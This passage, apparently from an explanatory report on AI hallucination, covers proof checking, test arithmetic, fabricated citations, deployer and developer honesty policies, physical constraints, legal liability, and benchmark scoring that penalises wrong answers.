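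Training on facts of nature instead of the internet probably does improve the candidates, and some experts told Broad that it gives scientific models an advantage over chatbots. Anandkumar's own advice was still "You need to test it." Although trRosetta was trained only on natural proteins, 102 of the 129 designs failed in the laboratory.

### A test that rejects every false step

Mathematicians have a nearly perfect test for proofs. They can write a proof in Lean, a language that first appeared in 2013, so that a computer checks every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how they could previously check a proof repeatedly and still discover a tiny error that ruined it.

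Lean has a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 begins with a = b and reaches

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

It then cancels a − b from both sides, which leaves a + b = b, or 2b = b. A tired reader may miss the mistake. Lean rejects the cancellation without a proof that a − b is nonzero, and no such proof exists because a equals b.

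Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Somebody could prove an easier statement and call it the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis for Lean's main library, so reviewers could compare the statement in this proof with one written independently of it.

A model searching for a proof can propose any number of false steps without harming the result, as long as a reliable checker rejects them. One false step ruins a proof, so under premise 5 mathematicians would tolerate less invention than almost anyone else, but with a reliable checker they can tolerate more. The checker doesn't supply ideas, however, and random guesses would almost never produce a long proof, so the model still has to invent good steps.

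### What a weak test lets through

Scientists in other fields usually rely on imperfect tests. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 possible drugs, of which 1% would work, and a test passes 90% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. Then 90 of the 100 working drugs pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 others. Only about 15% of the 585 drugs that pass would work.

The general formula is

share of passes that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

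Here π is the share of candidates that are true, s is the share of true candidates that pass, and f is the share of false candidates that pass. The table shows the results when s is 90%.

| True among all candidates | False ones pass 5% of the time | False ones pass 1% of the time | False ones never pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 100% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 100% |

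The last column represents a proof checker. With the other tests, the result depends on how good the candidates were. Generating ten times as many candidates of the same quality does not change the percentages, but it increases the number of false passes from 495 to 4,950. When candidates are easy to generate, a field that keeps using the same test can therefore accumulate many false findings.

A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it is also as accurate as the first, 81 good candidates and about 25 useless ones pass both, so about 77% of the survivors work. Repeating the first test won't have this effect if it wrongly passes the same useless candidates each time.

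Computer scores are a common but weak test of protein designs. *ProtDBench* (2026) warns that researchers have compared confidence scores with laboratory results only on limited data. The scores do contain some information. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs, reports that a newer score was noticeably better than a common older one at picking out the binders. But in Shanehsazzadeh's results, nobody could have predicted the failures from the scores, because the three proteins with the fewest successes had medians of 0.68 to 0.70 and two proteins with many successes had medians of 0.72.

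Laboratory tests are sometimes wrong too. The two laboratories in Shanehsazzadeh's study used different methods, and their results agreed for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. He settled most of the disagreements by a fixed rule and reviewed 14 designs one by one against both laboratories' raw data.

### What scientists think of models' hypotheses

A good test of ideas is of little use if the ideas are all alike. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses from language models. The researchers described each preprint's background and puzzle, but not its hypotheses, and asked 26 models to propose answers. The scientists then rated five of these answers for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their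 own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The models rarely produced a null hypothesis, which proposes that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does nothing for memory. People proposed one in only 0.8% of the papers, but every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where people had proposed one, no model did. Testing can't fix this omission, because a laboratory will not investigate the absence of an effect if nobody suggests it.

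Bao and colleagues suggest that the training data are partly responsible, since journals publish few findings of no effect. They also considered whether later training biases models toward answers that please users. But base models, which lack that training, did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

The evidence that models produce a narrow range of ideas is more mixed. Models without extended reasoning produced hypotheses similar to one another, but those from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors' hypotheses. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI ideas scored 21.3% lower on potential impact than human papers that followed up the same earlier work. That score is based on the citations of similar papers, and in a check on human papers, it correlated only weakly (0.155) with a paper's own citations.

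Scientists may also narrow the range of ideas themselves. In the survey, a hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. A model could offer 50 varied ideas and still contribute to a dull field if researchers pick only the five safest.

Some laboratories would like another model to choose instead. The automated judges that Bao and colleagues tried were poor substitutes for experts, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. They gave nearly everything an above-average score, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. They also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36.

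A judge that approves almost everything is a weak test. If 1% of hypotheses are true, and the judge passes 95% of the true ones and 85% of the false ones, only 1.1% of those that pass are true. But judges can improve. Bao and colleagues trained a model on scientists' ratings, and for pairs of biology hypotheses it picked the one that the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time.

The survey is a limited measure of the models' usefulness, mainly because nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. The participants also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue them even when they rated them equally highly. The models had one attempt each, without the discussion and revision that a research team would normally use.

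### Generated data in place of measurements

Invention is more dangerous in science when nobody plans to test it. Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, distinguishes two uses of generative models in omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. A model can suggest hypotheses, or it can supply data that biologists then analyze as if they had measured it. Burger compares a bad hypothesis to a weak student's mistaken hunch, which wastes some time and money, but bad data can lead directly to a false biological conclusion.

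The second problem can arise without anyone deciding to invent data. In spatial transcriptomics, researchers measure which genes are active at different points in a slice of tissue. Many readings are missing or too faint to use, so a model may fill them in. *From descriptive to generative* warns that filled-in values can produce false associations and need independent validation.

Suppose a model has learned from other tissues that gene B is usually active wherever gene A is, and it fills in a tumor's missing readings for B on that basis. A biologist who then looks for a relationship between the two genes will find a strong one, even if they are no longer linked in this tumor. The more readings are missing, the stronger the false evidence becomes.

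Burger told Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, that the gradual corruption of real data worries him more than a wholly invented finding. An investigator may not notice that software has strengthened or distorted a signal somewhere in a long series of processing steps. He also accepted that a hallucination might lead to a real discovery, as laboratory accidents have done, but it would need the same validation.

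Burger sees safer ways to use generated data, such as generating examples in which nothing interesting happens and using them to judge whether a real measurement is unusual. He argues that hallucinations would make these examples more varied, so researchers would miss some real effects but would not report false ones.

That argument depends on the errors adding variety. Suppose the level of a protein in healthy people has a standard deviation of 2 units, but the generated healthy people have a standard deviation of 4. A researcher who treats the most extreme 5% of generated values as unusual will need a difference of nearly 8 units to report an effect, and will miss most real ones. If the generated people are too alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold falls to about 2 units, and about a third of real healthy people will look abnormal. Generative models often produce less variety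 than their training data contain, so a laboratory needs to check that generated values have a similar spread to real ones before using the generated values as controls.

### References to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references show that untested inventions get into published science. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) checked references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 references to publications that did not exist, in 2,810 papers.

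| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Three reviewers checked a sample of the audit's results and found that 91% of the flagged references were fabricated. The true number of fabricated references is probably much higher, because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identification number from the medical database PubMed, and invented articles are less likely to have one.

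In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a broader method to 111 million references from four collections of papers. They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in several large databases, then subtracted the share from before language models became common to account for ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. They estimated that the four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references from 2025 alone. For August 2025, they estimated a rate of 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, which mainly holds social science and law preprints.

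This method cannot show that any particular reference came from a language model, and some of the increase could have another cause. But the rate was higher in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Most of the affected papers contained a few false references among many real ones, so the problem doesn't come mainly from a small number of fake papers.

Conference papers show the same increase. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

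Reviewers catch few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references in submissions to arXiv, a large preprint server, got past its moderators. When they followed preprints from the biology server bioRxiv into journals, 85.3% of the false references remained in the published versions. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Some fabricated references have since appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments.

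A language model that suggests a paper nobody has written may give a researcher a good idea for one. If the same title appears in a reference list, readers will think somebody has already done the work. A biologist can reasonably ask a model for 1,000 invented proteins and reject a manuscript because of one invented reference. She will test the proteins before anyone depends on them, though this takes a laboratory and several weeks. Readers will assume that the manuscript's author has already checked the references, which usually takes under a minute each. Under Premise 5, biologists would have to apply the same low tolerance to invented proteins and invented references.

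## How deployers can set the balance

A deployer is a company, laboratory or agency that puts a model to use. It decides which documents the model can consult, how people see the answers and who checks them, so it can allow a lot of invention in one place and very little in another. In 2023 Microsoft let users of its Bing chatbot make part of this choice.

### Bing's three modes

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which combined a language model with web search, to a wider audience on 7 February 2023. Later that month Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter, "Hallucinations = creativity." Willison (2023) quoted the post in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* and confirmed in an update that the account was Parakhin's.

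Parakhin reasoned that the model produces the most probable continuation of a text, which sometimes nobody has written before. He wrote that Microsoft could clamp down on hallucinations, but the result was "super-boring" because the chatbot would keep answering "I don't know" or just repeat search results, which are sometimes wrong too. His equation covers every new continuation, true or false, so it is as broad as Karpathy's use of "hallucination" later that year. He also thought the chatbot sounded too confident when it was guessing. Correcting its tone would not stop it from inventing content, but would make readers less likely to rely on what it invents.

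SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that by 2 March, Bing Chat users could choose between creative, balanced and precise responses. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* quotes Parakhin's advice to use Creative for generating new content, Balanced for common tasks such as search, and Precise for the most factual answers. In a reply quoted by OnMSFT, he said the modes used differently trained models and different prompts, which means they differed in more than temperature.

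The chosen mode applied to every request a user made while it was on. A user might choose Creative mode because a toast for a colleague's retirement needed invention, then ask when the company was founded and need a fact.

### Temperature, sources and refusals

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a museum's chatbot assigns a 60% probability to 1911 as the year the building opened and 40% to 1912, the correct year. At a temperature of 1, it gives the wrong year to about 60% of visitors. At 0.5 the share rises to 69%, and at 0.1 it reaches 98%. The error also becomes harder for staff to notice, because asking the question several times will rarely produce conflicting answers.

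If the model had given 1912 the highest probability, the lower temperature would have helped, which may be why Yang and colleagues found fewer errors at 0.4 than at 1.0. Lowering the temperature more dependably makes output repeatable, so the system is easier to test.

Grounding means giving the model relevant documents and telling it to answer from them. If the museum adds its own history page to the prompt, "1912" becomes much more likely. Unlike lowering the temperature, this supplies the missing information. It can still fail if the page is out of date, the search fetches a page about another building, or the model adds something that isn't on the page.

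Willison asked Bing who would win a debate about AI ethics between him and another blogger, Andy Baio. The chatbot searched the web and gave an answer that impressed him, but it credited the two men with raising a question he didn't think either had ever discussed. He points out that summarizing always involves replacing omitted details with something new, so even a grounded system can invent details. The museum could show visitors the passage behind each answer, since a link alone doesn't prove that the page supports the answer.

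A model can also decline to answer. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. One example uses MD5 hashes, codes that a program computes from a piece of text. A model may remember the hash of "hello" because it appears on many web pages, but if asked for the hash of "gremlin", it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that can compute it.

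A model often doesn't need to refuse a question when it is unsure of a detail. OpenAI also told its models to leave out uncertain details that an answer doesn't need, and to round uncertain numbers, for example by saying "over 100" instead of "127" for the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age. The museum's chatbot could likewise say that the building opened in the early 1910s instead of giving an exact year.

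OpenAI's ranking gives only an order, which isn't enough to determine whether a model that is 70% sure should answer. A deployer therefore has to set a confidence threshold that reflects how serious a mistake would be.

Routing avoids the main weakness of Bing's modes by choosing a setup for each request. A program sends a question about opening hours to a grounded system and a request for a ghost story to a freer one. Suppose the museum gets 900 factual questions and 100 requests for stories a day, and the router sends 5% of each to the wrong place. Then 45 factual questions go to the freer system and five story requests go to the grounded one. A dull reply to a story request does less harm than a false fact, so the museum should send doubtful cases to the grounded system.

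Some requests call for both fact and invention, such as a ghost story that also explains how a museum's building survived a wartime air raid. The museum could retrieve the facts first, then tell the writing model which ones it must keep and let it invent the rest.

### What developers' policies allow

Developers also write rules about when their models may say false things. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics. The model should supply them, because it isn't lying if the user can't reasonably expect the truth. OpenAI exempted creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning from its accuracy rule for the same reason.

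Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) reaches a similar result by distinguishing sincere from performative assertions, a distinction close to Searle's account of fiction. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speakers know does not directly express the speaker's own views, such as a line in a role-play or an argument in a persuasive essay the user requested. Claude, Anthropic's model, may also explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, because the context makes the framework clear. If the user asks whether tarot can predict anything, Claude's answer is sincere.

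Both policies depend on what the person in the conversation expects, but other people may see the output later, so a deployer has to consider where the text will go. OpenAI's sample reply to the satirist cites the Ministry of Finance for an unemployment rate of 2.3%. The satirist knows this is a joke, but someone who sees only that sentence on social media may not. Anthropic states that its honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, and that its rules on avoiding harm govern whether Claude should help one person deceive another.

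The two companies give deployers different powers. In OpenAI's 2025 version, developers could override the default of honesty with explicit instructions, although using the results to mislead people might break the company's usage policies. For instance, a developer could have a bot called Fred reply that it wasn't sure whether it ran on GPT-4. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude another name and keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude must never directly deny being Claude. Businesses also may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them.

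OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

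KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under an addition to OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, if a user asks for invented statistics in a satire, the model should not later invent statistics for that user's budget report.

These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by KIberblick, and the web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* carries a similar warning about Claude. A deployer therefore still has to test the model on its own users' requests.

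### Making output obey physical laws

For physical applications, a deployer can require output to obey a known law, such as conservation of mass. Suppose a sealed tank of water contains 10 grams of dye, and a model generates a picture of how much dye is in each of four equal sections. The true amounts are 2, 3, 1 and 4 grams. The model generates 2.5, 3.5, 0.1 and 4.5 grams, which add up to 10.6, or 0.6 grams more than the tank contains.

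A soft penalty discourages such violations during training by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = error on the data + λ(total − 10)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If flaws in the data pull the model toward a total of 10.6, and the error on the data is (total − 10.6)², the best compromise is 10.3 when λ is 1 and 10.06 when λ is 9. No finite λ brings the total to exactly 10, and a very large λ can leave the model poorly trained on everything else. The penalty also doesn't guarantee the correct total for a tank the model hasn't seen. Soft penalties, such as the violation losses in AlphaFold 2, suit laws that hold only approximately.

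A hard constraint applies to every output. One way to impose it is projection, which replaces the output with the nearest one that obeys the law. If x_i is the generated amount in section i, n the number of sections and M the required total, projection finds the amounts y_i that add up to M and make Σ(y_i − x_i)² as small as possible. The smallest sum comes from changing every section equally:

y_i = x_i + (M − Σ_j x_j) / n

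In the tank, each section loses 0.6/4, or 0.15 grams. The total is now right, but the third section contains −0.05 grams of dye, which is impossible. If the engineer also forbids negative amounts, the closest valid picture has no dye in the third section, and each of the others has about 0.17 grams less than the model generated.

| Picture | Amounts in the four sections (grams) | Total | Squared error |
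|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Generated | 2.5, 3.5, 0.1, 4.5 | 10.6 | 1.56 |
| Corrected total | 2.35, 3.35, −0.05, 4.35 | 10 | 1.47 |
| Corrected total, no negative amounts | 2.33, 3.33, 0, 4.33 | 10 | 1.33 |
| Lawful but false | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 16 |

If the true state obeys these two rules, projection cannot increase the overall squared error. It may still make one section worse, as it did with the third. Most of the error remains, because the correction removes only the part that changed the total. The picture in the last row is wrong in every section, but projection doesn't change it because its total is already 10. One total cannot determine four amounts, just as the crude scanner's totals could not determine four pixels.

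The conservation law also has to fit the situation. If the tank leaks, forcing the total to stay at 10 grams puts back dye that has leaked out. In a long rollout, projecting every step keeps the total constant, but the dye can still drift into the wrong part of the tank. A plausible swirl that conserves dye may be enough for an animator, but an engineer who needs to know whether dye has reached a particular outlet has to measure it there.

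### When outputs leave their setting

An output can become harmful after it leaves the setting it was made for. A hospital might generate a picture of a lung scan to decorate a leaflet, where it misleads nobody about a patient. If the picture ends up among the scans researchers use to train a tumor detector, it becomes false data.

In January 2026 the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho. It showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild", while "Whata Bod", just to the south, would escape the stronger gusts. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’*, in The Washington Post, reports that neither place exists and that the agency confirmed a link to generative AI. The office had used AI to make the base map on which it displayed the forecast.

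The wind forecast may have been sound. The meteorologist Chris Gloninger told the Post that a faulty graphic doesn't mean the science behind AI weather models is wrong. But residents use place names to find out whether a forecast applies to them, so they relied on the names even if the office thought of the map as a background. A spokeswoman called the names "illegible", but people could read them. The office posted the map on a Saturday and deleted it on Monday, the day the Post asked about it.

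John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products and that the missing label was probably an oversight. A label would have encouraged caution, but it wouldn't have shown which towns were real. Labels also disappear when people crop or repost an image. The office could have avoided the problem by using ordinary mapping software to place names from an official list.

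Under C2PA, a technical standard for provenance that several large technology and media companies support, a program embeds in a file a signed record of how it was made and edited, and anyone can check whether the record has changed since. A missing record proves little, because a screenshot does not keep the record and many genuine photographs never had one. Even an intact record shows where a file came from, not whether it is accurate, so the Idaho map could have carried one and still included Whata Bod.

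Records are more useful when they cover each part of an output separately. For the Idaho map, that would mean recording that the wind figures came from a forecast and the place names from an image generator. Biologists who fill in missing gene readings can mark each value as measured or generated, so that later analysts can leave out the generated ones.

Human reviewers can catch errors if they have something to compare the output with. Checking a few town names against a list takes a minute, but a radiologist who has only the reconstructed scan has nothing to check it against. Reviewers also become less alert when errors are rare, and someone who has approved 499 correct maps may barely look at the next one. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Post that people without training in checking for hallucinations won't realize they are making a mistake. The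 Weather Service had lost hundreds of employees in the previous year, and an agency that turns to AI because it is short of staff may also lack people to check the results.

### Legal duties and responsibility

In its voluntary guidance on generative AI, published in July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the problem "confabulation". The term covers confidently stated false content that may mislead users, including output that contradicts what the model generated earlier. A story that everyone knows is fiction therefore falls outside the term unless the story contradicts itself. NIST recommends checking a system's sources and citations before release and during use.

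The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy duty covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in many medical devices. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions, but the Act sets no maximum rate of hallucination. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU institutions have since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

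The EU AI Act does not cover AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory's protein generator can therefore be exempt from the accuracy duty while a hospital's scan-reading software is subject to it, although both are scientific. Premise 5 would set the same tolerance for both, whereas under European law theduty depends on the system's purpose.

The Act also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, though the requirement is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives publishers a reason to pay for human review, though a reviewed article can still be wrong.

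In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Software that reconstructs MRI scans usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. To get it, the manufacturer must show that the software is as safe and effective as a comparable product already on sale. A 2016 law exempted some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyzes medical images. No rule sets a separate limit on invented detail, so the manufacturer must address it in the evidence on safety and performance. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. If a doctor pastes a scan into a general chatbot whose maker never offered it for diagnosis, no manufacturer has shown that the chatbot is safe for that purpose, and the doctor and the hospital may have to answer for the result.

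Developers can be held responsible as well as deployers. Under EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026, people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A Canadian tribunal has held a deployer responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the passenger had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. In February 2024, it rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline never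 explained what kind of chatbot it was using.

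## How evaluators can score invented content

Before choosing a model, a deployer needs to know how often it is right, is wrong and declines to answer. A single hallucination score cannot show all three rates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

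| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. It is the better choice for a pub quiz, where wrong answers carry no penalty. GPT-5-mini is safer for questions about an elevator's weight limit, one of Kalai and colleagues' examples of a harmful error. A wrong answer may lead someone to overload the elevator, but a person who gets no answer can still look for the sign on the wall.

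### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that the usual way of grading models encourages hallucination. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, it scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by declining. Guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, so of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will tend to rank above the one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training methods and decide which version to release, so the grading affects how finished models behave.

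"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses conversations with real users and a scale from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as hallucinations, so it may also score a guess above "I don't know".

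Some tests ask the model to state its confidence and then report how well calibrated it is. Calibration is useful to know, but it doesn't measure hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to take points off for errors. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

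p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, and that simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats declining only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
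| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper gives the middle penalty as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has the correct figure of 3.

An evaluator can work out t from the consequences of an answer. Let b be the benefit of a correct answer and h the harm of a wrong one, both compared with getting no answer at all. Answering is worthwhile when pb is greater than (1 − p)h, which means that

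t = h / (b + h)

Suppose an office worker asks which form to file. The right answer saves her 10 minutes (b) and the wrong one wastes 30 (h), so t is 30/40, or 0.75. If the wrong form would waste 90 minutes, t rises to 0.9. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, h is zero and the rule becomes ordinary accuracy. An error always loses h/b points, which is the number of right answers needed to make up for it.

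Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses may score higher or lower than one that guesses often, depending on how large the penalty is. Stating it lets a single model do best at every penalty level, by guessing when the penalty is low and declining to answer when it is high.

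The rule doesn't apply to a request for a poem about the sea, because it needs a probability that the answer is correct, and a poem isn't correct or incorrect. If a grader counted each invented detail as an error, a refusal would score 0 and every poem would score less, so the best strategy would be to write nothing. If the grader counted nothing as an error, every poem would score 1, regardless of quality. Declining a factual question earns credit because it protects the user from a false belief, but a user who wants a poem doesn't need that protection. Kalai and colleagues therefore exempt fiction from their aim of eliminating confident falsehoods.

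Poems need judgments of quality and variety instead, which the creativity benchmarks are meant to provide. The penalty can still apply to a factual error inside a poem, such as a retirement verse that gets the year a colleague joined the company wrong.

### How the rule worked, and objections to it

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule would change which safeguards developers adopt. They gave SimpleQA to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the safeguard, each model answered a question twice, and the final reply was "I don't know" if the model judged its two answers inconsistent.

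The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also discarded some right ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it raised the other three models' scores too.

Most of this effect came from the penalty rather than from stating it, since a hidden penalty of one point also favored the safeguard in all four models. Stating the penalty had its own benefit, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues report that safeguards helped even when errors carried no penalty, but that test used a different procedure, which picked the better of the two answers instead of declining to answer.

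With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher, so a ranking based on this rule should also show how many questions each model answered.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that supplies one doesn't measure whether a model can recognize, without being told, that a mistake about an elevator's weight limit matters more than a mistake about an acronym. They add that a test with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure that, but somebody would have to estimate the harm of every possible mistake.

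The three categories of right, wrong and declined are also crude. Saying that a birthday is "sometime in autumn" is more useful than declining and safer than guessing a date, but the rule has no separate score for it. Long answers are even harder to score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) count a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. Suppose a biography makes 50 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 61%, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model should refuse to write the biography. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this, but a model could then raise its score by adding obvious facts.

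The rule also depends on the model's confidence roughly matching its accuracy. A model with 95% confidence in a common misconception will state it at every threshold in the table.

### Current benchmarks that penalize errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Leading models scored only slightly above 0 on the first version, released in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the scores probably understate the improvement.

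The ranking depends on how heavily the measure penalizes errors. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon's published scores imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. If an error does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.1 is the better choice for questions like these. If an error does more harm than that, Carbon is better. With three points deducted per error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, if their answers stayed the same.

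A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that gets 99 questions out of 100 right and one wrong has a rate of 100%, while a model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%.

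Artificial Analysis also runs a benchmark of 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. A document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that matters to the work. This stops a model from earning points for a well-written brief that cites an invented case. But the score for a task can't fall below zero, so a model still isn't penalized for attempting work it will probably get wrong.

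### The best of many tries and the worst

A novelist who asks for ten opening paragraphs needs only one to be good. If each has an independent 30% chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one is 97%. A clinic that sends ten generated letters to patients without checking them needs all ten to be right. Even if each letter has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 74%.

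Evaluators measure the novelist's chance of success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and the clinic's with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If a model has answered a question n times and been right c times, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. Suppose a model is right on five tries out of six. Every set of four tries includes a right answer, so pass@4 is 1. But all four answers are right in only C(5, 4) = 5 of the C(6, 4) = 15 possible sets, so pass^4 is one third.

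*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied both measures to 18 models. Its 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, are ones most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On single tries, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly, and each could solve at least one variant in every family. When a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, 16 answers in all, the five averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

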